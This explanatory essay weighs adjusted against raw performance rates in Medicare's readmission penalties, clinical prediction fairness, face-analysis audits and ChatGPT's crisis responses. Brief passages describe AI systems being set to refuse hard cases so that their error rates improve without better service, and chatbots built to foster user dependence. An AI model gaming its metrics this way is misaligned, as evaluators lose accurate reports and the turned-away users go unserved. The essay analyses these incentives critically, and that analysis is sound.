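The two most recent annual payment rules kept peer grouping. According to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care* (2026), the 2025 rule changed the records used in the calculation, starting with fiscal 2027. The calculation now includes patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries, and uses two years of records instead of three. The rule of July 2026 added sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the conditions that can lead to a penalty. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital Prospective* (2026), hospitals will receive two years of confidential estimates before sepsis affects payments in fiscal 2030. The CMS guide, updated in March 2026, still lists each hospital's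 peer group and the group's median ratios among the figures that hospitals may check. The Cures Act requires the grouping, so CMS could not abolish it through a payment rule alone.

Medicare penalized 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 (Scheetz, 2026, *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*). That is about 80% of hospitals, up from 78% a year earlier (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*).

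Medicare has been less consistent about rewarding hospitals for good care of poor patients. In 2023 CMS adopted an equity bonus for the separate Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money based on performance. Hospitals were to earn extra points if they performed well and treated many dual-eligible patients. CMS removed the bonus in its 2025 rule. HFMA describes a fiscal 2027 score that rewards achievement and improvement on each measure, with no extra points for the share of poor patients a hospital treats.

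## The case for adjusting

People who favour adjustment argue that a raw comparison holds a hospital or an AI system responsible for the cases it received as well as for how it handled them. In *Adjusting quality measures for social risk factors can promote equity in health*, Nerenz, Austin and colleagues (2021) make this argument about poverty and other social risk factors. They consider adjusting for these factors necessary in defined circumstances, and propose that adjustment should be the default when there are valid empirical arguments both for and against adjusting a measure.

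### Outcomes that providers only partly control

HealthPayerIntelligence's *Social Risk Adjustment Promotes Health Equity In Value Based Care* summarises the argument that whether a patient returns to hospital depends on personal behaviour and community resources as well as the care they received. In a statement published by Medical Xpress (2021), Nerenz said the dispute is about whether penalties "reflect true differences in quality of care" or factors outside providers' control.

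Supporters differ on how little control a provider must have over an outcome to justify adjustment. Henry Ford Health System's *Making the Case for Adjusting Quality Measures for Social Risk Factors* (2021) supports adjustment where providers cannot mitigate the effect of social risk. *Addressing social risk factors in value-based payment* (Jaffery and Gelb Safran, 2021) describes a weaker premise, that good outcomes for patients at greater social risk are harder to achieve or take different resources. Under this premise, a hospital could prevent some readmissions by paying for taxis to follow-up appointments, but it would need more money than a hospital whose patients own cars. That could justify paying the first hospital more rather than adjusting its readmission rate.

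Simpson's paradox can also make better care look worse in a raw comparison. A safety-net hospital could have lower readmission rates than a suburban hospital for both poor and richer patients, yet a higher rate overall because it treats more poor patients, who are readmitted more often. A payer that fined hospitals for high raw rates would fine the better hospital.

*Society of General Internal Medicine Position Statement on Social Risk and Equity* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes a "Reverse Robin Hood" effect, in which some of these Medicare programs take money from providers with many poor patients and often give it to better-financed ones. In Medicare's purchasing program for hospitals, which is separate from the readmission penalties, 63% of safety-net hospitals lost money in 2014, compared with 51% of other hospitals. In a program for doctors' practices, the gap between practices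 with many poor patients and those with few shrank substantially when researchers adjusted for more medical and social traits.

As with the readmission penalties, these figures show who lost money but not how much of the difference came from worse care. Nerenz and colleagues want a default for this kind of uncertainty. Adjusting when one should not leaves some bad care unpunished, while failing to adjust when one should takes money from hospitals that poor patients depend on. They see adjustment as an important way to avoid worsening inequity.

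Someone who thinks the second mistake is worse can use the same uncertainty to defend the opposite default. ASPE, the federal health department's policy office, concluded in its 2020 report that many quality measures should not be adjusted for social risk, partly because adjustment could mask inequities. Alberti, Teigland and Nerenz disputed that conclusion in *To design equitable value-based payment systems, we must adjust for social risk*. The default therefore depends on which mistake someone thinks does more damage, and that depends partly on the size of the fine, because a wrong number costs a hospital much less in a confidential report than in a payment formula.

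### Avoiding hard cases

Another argument for adjustment is that anyone judged on a raw error rate can improve it by turning hard cases away. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 warning from the National Academy of Medicine that payment programs may discourage providers from taking patients at high social risk if the programs ignore that risk. The blog Healthcare Economist describes a choice between setting different standards for different patients and having doctors try to avoid some patients.

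Developers can gain a lot by having their systems avoid hard cases. If the developer of system A in the first section's example made it refuse all the hard cases, its raw error rate would fall from 8.4% to 2% without the product getting any better.

An observed-over-expected ratio greatly reduces the reward for refusing hard cases. If a product performs exactly at the standard rates, its ratio is 1 whichever cases it accepts. But a product that beats the standard by more on easy cases than on hard ones can still gain by refusing the hard ones. If system A did this and the standard rates stayed fixed, its ratio would improve from 0.95 to 0.71. Direct standardisation would at least make the refusal obvious, because A would no longer have an error rate for hard cases.

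New York's experience with heart surgery suggests that adjusting for difficulty does not stop providers from avoiding hard cases. In the early 1990s the state began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Dranove and colleagues (2003) studied Medicare patients and concluded that such report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had led providers to select healthier patients for surgery. The report cards also improved how patients were matched with hospitals, but overall they raised spending and worsened outcomes, particularly for sicker patients.

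Surgeons can still avoid risky patients under adjustment, because they may know about risks that the formula leaves out. Suppose the formula gives a patient a 4% risk of death, but the surgeon sees a frailty that the form does not record and puts the risk at 10%. Operating would add 0.10 to the surgeon's likely number of deaths but only 0.04 to the expected number, so a surgeon who cares about the published ratio has a reason to decline. Surgeons who distrust the formula may decline even when it is accurate.

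This evidence weakens the claim that adjustment protects hard cases, but it does not support using raw rates. A raw comparison would make no allowance for the frail patient's higher risk, so the surgeon would have a stronger reason to refuse the patient. New York's results are evidence against publishing surgeons' death rates without also tracking which patients they turn away.

An AI developer may find it easier than a surgeon to refuse hard cases. It can leave a language out of its product or program the product to return nothing when confidence is low. If transcription software returns no text for the noisiest recordings, those recordings are missing from both the error count and the case count, and adjusting for noise among the remaining recordings would not account for them. An evaluator who wants to discourage this should count refusals separately for easy and hard cases and publish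 them beside the error rate. Not every refusal should count as an error, since an AI medical scribe that leaves a drug dose blank may do less harm than one that guesses. The New York study concerned surgeons, so it cannot show how strongly developers would respond to published error rates.

### Why true positive rates differ under a calibrated model

The arguments so far concern comparisons between providers. Researchers in clinical prediction make a more technical argument for adjusting when one model serves several groups of patients.

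A hospital might use a model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within six months, and offer those above a threshold a consultation on palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness. A model's *true positive rate* is the share of actual cases that it flags. Here, that is the share of patients who died within six months for whom the model had prompted a consultation. A popular standard of fairness, *equal opportunity*, requires this rate to be the same for every group.

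The model in the next example is perfectly *calibrated* in both groups, which means that exactly 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk have the outcome, as do exactly 50% of those it gives a 50% risk. Each group has 1,000 people, and the threshold is 0.25.

| | People at risk 0.1 | Deaths among them | People at risk 0.5 | Deaths among them | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 50 | 500 | 250 | 250 / 300 = 83.3% |
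| Group B | 900 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 50 / 140 = 35.7% |

In both groups, the model flags everyone at risk 0.5 and nobody at risk 0.1. Yet it flags five in six of the people who die in group A and just over a third of those who die in group B. Most deaths in group B occur among the 900 people at low risk because there are so many of them, and the model cannot distinguish the 90 who will die from the rest.

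Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Marginal cases are those at the threshold, where a slightly stricter or more lenient rule would change the decision. A true positive rate averages over everyone who has the outcome, however far they are from the threshold. Two groups can therefore face the same threshold and still have different true positive rates, because risk is distributed differently within each group. The statistics blog debugndiscover concludes that a gap in true positive rates is not by itself evidence of a biased algorithm.

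The problem arises because predictions are uncertain. A model that predicted exactly who would die would have a true positive rate of 100% in every group. Equal flagging rates would be harder to achieve, and *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly accurate model might never meet such a standard if the outcome is more common in one group.

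In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show infra-marginality in real data on diabetes. They estimated the risk of diabetes for about 18,000 American adults from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Earlier research suggested that a typical patient benefits from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. If that threshold were used for everyone, the model would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes but fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. White patients are more often at low risk, with 76% of them above the threshold compared with 93% of Asian patients.

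An evaluator could make the two miss rates equal, at 0.7%, by lowering the threshold for white patients to 0.9% and raising it for Asian patients to 2.5%. Some white patients would then get a test whose drawbacks are likely to outweigh its benefits for them, and some Asian patients would no longer get a test that is likely to help them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that making error rates equal can harm people in both groups. The example also shows that the raw miss rate can be higher for the group at lower risk, since the model misses a larger share of cases among white patients although Asian patients are at greater risk of diabetes.

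### The adjusted true positive rate

*Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences* (Hegarty, Linn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, the *adjusted true positive rate*, that removes the effect of infra-marginality. It estimates what a group's true positive rate would be if its risks had the same distribution as a reference group's. This is a form of direct standardisation with levels of risk as the strata. A second post on debugndiscover, by a researcher who works with some of Hegarty's team, sets out four steps.

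The first step is to calibrate the risk separately for each group. Let g be the model's score for a person. The calibrated risk r is the share of people in the same group with that score who have the outcome. The true positive rate for the group can then be written as

true positive rate = Σ flagᵢ rᵢ / Σ rᵢ

where flagᵢ is 1 if person i's score g is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over everyone in the group. The denominator is the number of people expected to have the outcome, and the numerator is the number of those whom the model flags.

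Calibrating scores separately for each group matters because the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also fitted a diabetes model that ignored race and ethnicity. Nearly 2% of the Asian patients to whom it gave a risk of 1.15% had diabetes. If everyone followed that model's advice, almost 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from. Comparing people with equal calibrated risks can reveal this fault, which comparing people with equal scores would hide.

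The second step is to estimate the density ratio, which says how common each level of risk is in the reference group relative to the group under study:

w(r) = share of the reference group at risk r / share of the studied group at risk r

With group A as the reference, the ratio for group B is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, at risk 0.1 and 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, at risk 0.5. Risk takes many values in real data, and debugndiscover recommends modelling the logarithm of the ratio directly instead of estimating the two distributions separately.

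The third step is to give each person in the studied group the weight w for their level of risk. Group B's 900 low-risk people then count as 500, and its 100 high-risk people also count as 500. The last step is to recompute the rate with the weights:

adjusted true positive rate = Σ flagᵢ rᵢ wᵢ / Σ rᵢ wᵢ

For group B, the numerator is 100 × 0.5 × 5 = 250, and the denominator is 250 + (900 × 0.1 × 0.556) ≈ 300. The adjusted rate is 250 / 300 = 83.3%, the same as group A's. The raw gap of 47.6 points came entirely from the groups' different distributions of risk.

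Adjusting does not remove the gap for every model. Suppose a worse model gives half of group B's high-risk people a score of only 0.2, although they are as likely to die as the other half. These 50 people fall below the threshold. Group B's raw true positive rate drops to 25 / 140, or 17.9%, and its adjusted rate to 125 / 300, or 41.7%. The adjusted gap is 41.7 points, which reflects the model's failure to identify half of group B's high-risk people.

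This result depends on basing the flag on the model's own score. The formula printed by debugndiscover instead counts a person as flagged if their *calibrated* risk is above the threshold. The 50 people the worse model missed have a calibrated risk of 0.5, so that formula would count them as flagged and give group B an adjusted rate of 83.3%. Because calibration has already corrected the scores, the formula would give every group the reference group's rate, and the adjusted gap would always be zero, however badly the model performed.

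Hegarty and colleagues demonstrate their measure in numerical experiments where the relationship between score and risk differs between groups. They also apply it to a real model that predicts mortality among hospital in-patients and is meant to speed up referrals for palliative care.

Like other forms of direct standardisation, the measure depends on the reference population. If group B were the reference, both groups in the first example would have an adjusted rate of 35.7% instead of 83.3%. The gap would still be zero, but neither percentage would describe what both groups experience. Weighting can also make an estimate fragile, since five-sixths of group B's weighted deaths come from 100 people, a tenth of its members, and a few chance deaths among them would noticeably change the result. If a group had nobody at high risk, reweighting could not make up for the missing cases. It can also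 mislead if the records are a biased selection of patients, as Pfohl and colleagues warn. Debugndiscover advises publishing the raw and adjusted gaps together, because the raw gap still describes what patients and staff encounter.

### The patients a model still misses

Even with an adjusted gap of zero, 90 people in group B died without a consultation. Because adjusting does not undo that harm, some researchers prefer to compare raw true positive rates. *What makes clinical machine learning fair* (2025), an ethics framework for clinical models, chooses the raw rate because a missed case can be life-threatening. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) applies the same standard to a calculator for urinary tract infections in children, on the grounds that infected children should have an equal chance of being identified regardless of race.

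Defenders of adjustment can accept that these misses matter and still object to equalising the raw rates. In the example with the calibrated model, raising group B's rate to 83.3% would mean finding about 67 more of the people who will die. They are scattered among 900 people at risk 0.1, so the hospital would have to flag about 667 of those people, and 600 of them would survive. Nobody at risk 0.1 in group A would get a consultation, so the hospital would treat people with equal risks differently because of their group.

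Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose judging models by how much good they do in each group. The usual formula subtracts the cost of false alarms from the value of correct flags:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × τ / (1 − τ)

Here N is the number of people and τ is the threshold. A threshold of 0.25 implies that three false alarms cancel out the benefit of one correct flag. With the single threshold, group B has 50 correct flags and 50 false alarms, for a net benefit of about 33 correct flags per 1,000 people. After equalisation it has about 117 correct flags and 650 false alarms, and the net benefit is −100. By this measure, the change that was supposed to help group B would leave it worse off than having no model.

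That conclusion depends on the threshold being right. A palliative care consultation may do so much good, and so little harm to someone who did not need it, that a 10% risk justifies one. In that case the hospital should lower the threshold for both groups, to reach the 90 people missed in group B and the 50 missed in group A.

The objection is harder to answer if group B's patients look low-risk because the model has less information about them. A calibrated risk depends on the information available to the model, as debugndiscover acknowledges. Group B's 900 people at risk 0.1 might really be 100 people at risk 0.5 and 800 at risk 0.05, whom a blood test could tell apart. If doctors order that test less often for group B, the model can be perfectly calibrated and still have less information about group B than about group A. The adjusted gap would be zero, even though with the test results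 the model would flag 200 people in group B instead of 100, and its true positive rate there would double to 71.4%.

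## The case for reporting unadjusted rates

People who favour unadjusted rates object that a hospital or an AI system can fail one group more often than another even when the adjusted gap is zero. They believe hospitals and developers could fix much of what adjustment removes, and that publishing the unadjusted gap pressures them to do so.

In American health care, Medicare and its advisers accept adjustment for age and illness, and object only to adjustment for poverty and other social risk factors. In AI, the same arguments can support reporting rates with no adjustment at all.

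### Masked disparities and lower standards

In a proposed rule for fiscal 2013, the first year of the readmission penalties, Medicare expressed concern that adjusting for social factors would "mask potential disparities or minimize incentives to improve the outcomes of disadvantaged populations" (quoted in Alberti and Baker, 2020, *Dual eligible patients are not the same*).

Masking can happen because a regression estimates the effect of poverty from past records. If hospitals have been giving poor patients hurried discharge instructions, the extra readmissions that follow become part of the estimated effect. The formula then counts them as expected at every hospital that treats poor patients. A hospital that keeps giving hurried instructions gets a ratio of about 1, and its published figures don't reveal the problem.

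The argument about incentives is weaker. Under social adjustment, each readmission a hospital prevents still lowers its ratio. Adjustment does make it easier for a hospital with many poor patients to get below the penalty threshold, where further improvement saves it no money. But that is true of every hospital below the threshold, with or without adjustment.

According to California Healthline's *ACA's Readmissions Program Could Be Penalizing Certain Hospitals*, CMS also warned that adjustment could hold hospitals with many low-income patients to lower standards. *Risk Adjusting Medicare Advantage Star Ratings for Socioeconomic Status*, a commentary on the ratings of private Medicare plans, argues that adjustment "locks in lower expectations" for the people who most need better care. It favors paying plans more for their poorer members, which Medicare has done since 2017, and reporting results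 separately by socioeconomic status.

*Reducing Disparities Requires Multiple Strategies* supports adjustment. It quotes the National Academies' view that an allowance is justified if good care for poor patients is "more difficult on average", even if it is not impossible. It also defends the index that Medicare uses to adjust the ratings, which is based on comparing poor and richer members within each plan. If poor people tend to belong to bad plans, comparing members across plans would count the plans' low quality as an effect of poverty.

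This method does not fully answer the masking argument. If almost every plan serves its poor members less well, the differences within plans partly reflect that worse service, and the index treats it as normal. The hospital data are consistent with this possibility, because Silvestri and colleagues found a higher readmission risk for poorer patients at more than 97% of hospitals.

### ASPE's advice in 2020

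ASPE's *Social Risk Factors and Performance in Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2020) recommends for or against adjusting for social risk, depending on the type of measure and how it is used.

| Type of measure | Adjust in public reports? | Adjust in payment programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Process, such as giving aspirin for a heart attack | No | No |
| Outcome, such as readmission | No | No |
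| Patients' ratings of their care | Yes | Yes |
| Resource use, such as spending per patient | No | Yes |
| Overall performance score | No | No |

ASPE's reasoning is simplest for measures of process, such as whether a hospital gives aspirin. The hospital controls that decision, and a patient's poverty is no reason to withhold the drug. Adjustment could hide disparities and "excuse the delivery of differential care". The argument is less clear for outcomes, which also depend on what happens after a patient goes home. ASPE still opposed adjusting them, arguing that hospitals can prevent readmissions among poor patients through discharge planning, follow-up care and referrals to social services.

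The exceptions follow from what each number is used for. People with less education tend to rate the same health plan more favourably, so adjusting patients' ratings corrects for how people answer surveys. For spending, ASPE wanted payment programs to adjust for the extra resources that poor patients may need, but wanted public reports to show unadjusted figures so that consumers would know what care to expect.

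ASPE also recommended publishing each measure separately for dual-eligible patients and everyone else. Even an unadjusted rate can hide a disparity if it covers the whole hospital.

Congress had adopted peer grouping as a compromise for readmissions. ASPE considered it another form of lower standard, because a hospital with many poor patients can escape a penalty despite doing worse than a hospital that pays one. ASPE wanted Medicare to end peer grouping, but only after introducing other help for safety-net hospitals, such as extra payments. ASPE acknowledged that without such payments, providers might have a reason to avoid poor patients.

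ASPE's general criteria could support either side of the readmission dispute. Under them, results should be adjusted when patients' needs drive the differences, but not when the provider has most of the control or is biased. Hospitals and their critics disagree about which case applies to readmissions, so ASPE's advice depends on its judgement that hospitals have enough control.

CMS's *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023) reprints ASPE's table for people who design measures, and tells them to ensure that social factors do not obscure gaps in care. It also uses kidney failure to illustrate a mediator. A measure of hospital deaths may adjust for kidney failure that patients had when they arrived, but if poor care in the hospital caused it, adjusting for it would hide the harm. Critics of adjustment in AI similarly complain that developers often create the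 difficulty they want adjusted for.

### Gender Shades and its effect on vendors

The people a system serves experience its raw error rate. If face analysis software misclassifies a third of the women in some group, attributing the errors to lighting or camera quality does not reduce how many of them those women encounter. In one case, publishing raw rates also seems to have led companies to improve their products.

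Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin, so they assembled a new collection balanced by gender and skin type. They then calculated error rates for four groups. Darker-skinned women had the highest error rates, up to 34.7%, while the rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8%.

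*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, notes that Buolamwini and Gebru found larger disparities when they compared four groups defined by both gender and skin type than when they compared by either trait alone. Face++'s system, for example, had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the vendors named in the first audit had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. A further audit, *Saving Face* (2020), used a different set of photographs, which showed celebrities, and measured the gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, both of which had updated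 their products after earlier public audits. It was 19.10 points for Clarifai, similar to the gaps in the original audit.

A before-and-after comparison alone could not rule out that face analysis was improving everywhere. The gap at Clarifai makes that explanation less likely, although the sample was small and the companies may have differed in other ways. The improvement was also limited to what the auditors had measured. *Saving Face* found large disparities at the audited companies on tasks other than classifying gender. *Two-Face* (2021) reports that later audits of commercial systems still found disparities, and that IBM stopped developing facial recognition. Audits have since extended to image generators, which *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* examines for gender and skin-tone bias.

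An adjusted comparison might have put less pressure on vendors. If a vendor had adjusted for how often similar faces appeared in its training data, the gap could have been small, as with the unfamiliar accent in the first section. That would have given the vendor an excuse for its shortage of data instead of a reason to collect more. But the audits do not show that all adjustment is harmful. Buolamwini and Gebru chose a balanced set of photographs because the case mix in existing sets was misleading.

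### Repairing the causes of difficulty

More training data will not close every gap. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, distinguish between a model that performs worse than it could for a group and a task that is harder for that group even with the best possible model. For a model that estimates the probability of a disease, they divide the average squared error in each group into three parts:

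expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the difference between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction across many possible training sets. Variance is how much the model's predictions change from one training set to another. Irreducible error is the error that would remain even with unlimited training data and an ideal model, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Collecting more records from a group can reduce bias and variance for that group, but not irreducible error.

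In a study by Larrazabal and colleagues that Petersen's team discusses, models that read chest X-rays performed worse for women than for men on some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), even when trained only on women. One likely reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the image. Someone who favours adjustment could treat this as difficulty outside the developer's control.

Petersen and colleagues respond that such difficulty is often repairable. Error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. In the previous section's example, the irreducible squared error for group B's 900 low-risk people is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per person without the blood test. Once the test has separated them into 100 people at 50% risk and 800 at 5%, the average falls to (100 × 0.25 + 800 × 0.0475) / 900 = 0.07.

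The table summarises the causes of unequal performance that Petersen and colleagues identify, with ways to detect and remedy each one.

| Cause | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or biased labels, or an unrepresentative selection of patients | Consult medical experts; compare the labels with other health outcomes; collect more accurate labels | Predict a different outcome; use training methods that tolerate bias |
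| The same inputs imply different risks in different groups | Try balanced training data or a separate model for each group | Use separate models; collect more information about each patient |
| The model is too simple to fit groups with different inputs | Try balanced data or a more flexible model | Use a more flexible model |
| A flexible model has too few examples from a group | Measure how its performance changes as examples are added | Collect more examples; restrict the model's flexibility |
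| The task is harder for a group | Estimate the uncertainty that remains with ample data | Take additional or different measurements; redefine the task or the patients it covers |

Labels are the recorded answers used to train and test a model. In one well-known case, a commercial program used patients' past health care costs as the label for their need for care. Because access to care differed by race, the program's estimates of need were severely biased, and a test against the same costs would not have revealed the problem. Purely random label errors, however, can make a model look worse than it is. Better labels can also narrow performance gaps. When Daneshjou and colleagues retrained skin disease models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, the differences in performance between skin colours shrank greatly.

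Petersen and colleagues call their general approach "leveling up", which means improving results for the worse-served group instead of degrading them for the other group. They write that none of the causes they discuss makes a performance gap "unsalvageable", but they acknowledge that detection is difficult and that their remedies are not guaranteed to work. For instance, records alone cannot establish whether one group has less of a disease or doctors diagnose it less often in that group.

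Their argument undermines the inference that because a group's cases are harder, nobody could have done better. It does not require evaluators to report only raw rates. They warn that a gap between women and men may be a gap between old and young patients if the women in the test are older, and they recommend testing finer subgroups. The existence of a remedy also does not settle who should provide it. A software company can collect better labels, for example, but only a hospital can order another kind of scan.

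### Chatbot users in crisis

A company whose consumer chatbot has unusually young or distressed users might ask evaluators to allow for this when comparing rates of harmful responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the numbers needed to examine such a request. The table shows the estimated share of ChatGPT's weekly users with each sign of distress, and how often two versions of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in tests built from difficult conversations.

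| Sign | Share of weekly users | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

The percentages of users describe ChatGPT's case mix rather than its harm rate. About 1,500 of every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but most of them may receive a good response. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests deliberately used cases that existing models handled badly, so the test scores do not measure the harm rate in ordinary use. For real conversations, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%, but the October 2025 post gives no absolute rate.

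The improvement still matters for adjustment, because an evaluator who had treated conversations about suicide as inherently hard would have allowed for failures that OpenAI was able to reduce with an update. The test scores may overstate the gain, since a new model tends to do better on cases selected for an old model's failures. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller reduction in undesirable responses, between 39% and 52%. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements. Even the reduction they found is a large change in how the system responds to people in the same kind of distress.

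OpenAI has described other faults that it could address. Its *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's safeguards could fail in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious content was. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company had begun to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently, and planned stronger protections for teenagers. OpenAI chooses how to protect young users, even though the chatbot has no control over their age.

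Whether adjustment would excuse such faults depends on the method. If two chatbots respond to equally distressed people and one gives more harmful answers, direct standardisation will show a higher harm rate for that one. An observed-over-expected ratio can hide a weakness that the whole industry shares, so the objection that adjustment locks in low expectations applies to AI too. Suppose every chatbot mishandles 10% of conversations about suicide. A company with 6,000 such conversations a week would mishandle 600, exactly the expected number, and its ratio would be 1.

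Emotional attachment is a worse candidate for adjustment than age, because the product may cause it. If a company designs a chatbot to encourage dependence, it will have more dependent users, and adjusting for them would reward the design. Earlier conversations with the chatbot can also contribute to users' distress. And since companies identify distressed users with their own software, adjustment would give them a reason to apply the label broadly. A company that counted mild sadness as a crisis would raise its expected number of harmful responses, so its adjusted rate would look better even if its responses hadn't improved.

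### When raw rates punish good service

The main reply, also made in the hospital dispute, is that raw rates make a system look worse for serving more people in need. Suppose two chatbots each have a million weekly users. Chatbot A has 1,500 users who discuss suicidal plans and mishandles 10% of those conversations. Chatbot B, which many people use for emotional support, has 6,000 such users and mishandles 5%. The raw rates are 150 mishandled conversations per million users for A and 300 for B, so B looks twice as dangerous even though a person in crisis is half as likely to get a bad response from it.

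If regulators fined companies according to these raw rates, B could reduce its fines by turning away distressed users. Suppose it turned away 4,500 of them and they all moved to A. B would then mishandle 75 conversations a week instead of 300, but A would mishandle 600 instead of 150. The total would rise from 450 to 675, so more people would be harmed even though B's raw rate had improved greatly.

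This reply is a successful argument against ranking or fining companies by a single raw rate, but a much weaker one against publishing raw rates. B fails 300 real people each week, and an adjusted figure of 75 per million (what B's rate would be with A's users) does not measure how many there are. The raw total also shows where further improvement would help the most people.

The dispute over Medicare is similar. The National Academies' *Accounting for Social Risk Factors in Medicare Payment* (2017) warns that every approach, including leaving things as they are, can have unintended consequences. These include weaker incentives to improve and hidden disparities, but also underpaying providers that serve poor patients and giving them reasons to avoid those patients. ASPE's solution, extra money for safety-net providers, is harder to apply to consumer chatbots because no equivalent of Medicare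 pays companies for accepting users in crisis.

Reporting a separate rate for each group of users would avoid much of the problem without adjustment. A and B could each publish how many users discussed suicidal plans and what share of those conversations the system mishandled. Readers would see that B responds better than A to people in crisis and that more people in crisis use it. They would also see that B still mishandles 5% of these conversations, which a ratio to the industry average would not show.

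Separate reporting works less well if people with the same label have different needs. Alberti and Baker criticize Medicare's confidential reports for comparing hospitals' dual-eligible patients as though they faced the same hardships everywhere. In their data on American counties, the association between dual eligibility and readmission shrank by 22% when they accounted for air pollution, poor housing and food insecurity. County averages don't measure how much these conditions affect individual patients, but the same problem can arise with chatbots. B's users in crisis may be more severely ill than A's. If so, even the comparison between 5% and 10% would understate how well B serves them.

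## The case for adjusting only for some differences

Many researchers and officials would adjust for some differences rather than all or none. They would adjust for a patient's age but perhaps not for poverty, or for street noise but not for an accent that the developers left out of the training data. To do this fairly, they need a rule for choosing the variables, because an analyst who can choose freely can often make a gap shrink or grow. Medicare, health researchers and scholars of discrimination law have each proposed rules, which sometimes conflict.

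### Factors unrelated to quality

In its 2023 guide, CMS tells people who design quality measures to adjust for a patient factor if it is correlated with the outcome but not with the quality of care. A factor meets both conditions if patients who have it do worse even though clinicians treat them exactly like everyone else. If the factor is related to quality, CMS recommends *stratification*, which means reporting results separately for each group without adjusting for the factor that defines the groups.

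| Relationship to quality | Factor can be observed | Factor cannot be observed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Patient group stratification | Peer group stratification |
| Uncorrelated | Risk adjustment | Reliability adjustment |

Peer group stratification compares similar providers with one another, as the readmission program does. Reliability adjustment corrects for the erratic results of providers with few cases, but it does not make up for the missing factor, so a large hospital whose patients are frailer than its records show would still look worse than it is.

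In the first section's transcription example, an evaluator following this table would adjust for street noise and report results separately for the unfamiliar accent. This choice is easy only because the example states where the errors come from. In practice, nobody can calculate the correlation between poverty and quality without a separate measure of quality. CMS's *Risk Adjustment/Stratification Procedures* tells developers to rely on published research and expert opinion, supported by data analysis where possible. Experts who disagree about whether hospitals neglect poor patients will therefore put poverty in different rows of the table.

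Poverty could also belong in both rows. A patient may return to hospital both because he lives alone and because a nurse rushed through his discharge instructions. For such cases, CMS suggests combining adjustment with stratification. It also cites guidance that calls for at least reporting risk-adjusted results separately by social and functional risk, even when the formula does not adjust for those factors.

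### The within-provider rule

Poverty can be correlated with quality in two ways. Poor patients may go to worse hospitals, or they may get worse care than richer patients at the same hospital. Nerenz and colleagues, whose argument HealthPayerIntelligence summarises, would separate the two with a regression of this form:

logit P(bad outcome) = a + b × (person's risk factor) + c × (provider's share of such people) + provider effect

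Here logit P means log( P / (1 − P) ), as in the earlier regressions, and the risk factor is 1 for a poor patient and 0 for any other patient. The coefficient b measures the difference between poor and other patients at the same provider. The coefficient c measures the difference between similar patients at providers that serve different shares of poor people. The provider effect is the remaining difference specific to each provider.

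Under the within-provider rule, an analyst adjusts only for b, because c may reflect worse care at the providers that poor people use. Adjusting for c would build that worse care into the formula's predictions. The next example uses percentage points instead of log odds to keep the arithmetic simple. Each hospital has 1,000 patients.

| | Share of patients who are poor | Readmission rate, richer patients | Readmission rate, poor patients | Raw rate |
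|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital X | 10% | 15% | 17% | 15.2% |
| Hospital Y | 50% | 18% | 20% | 19.0% |

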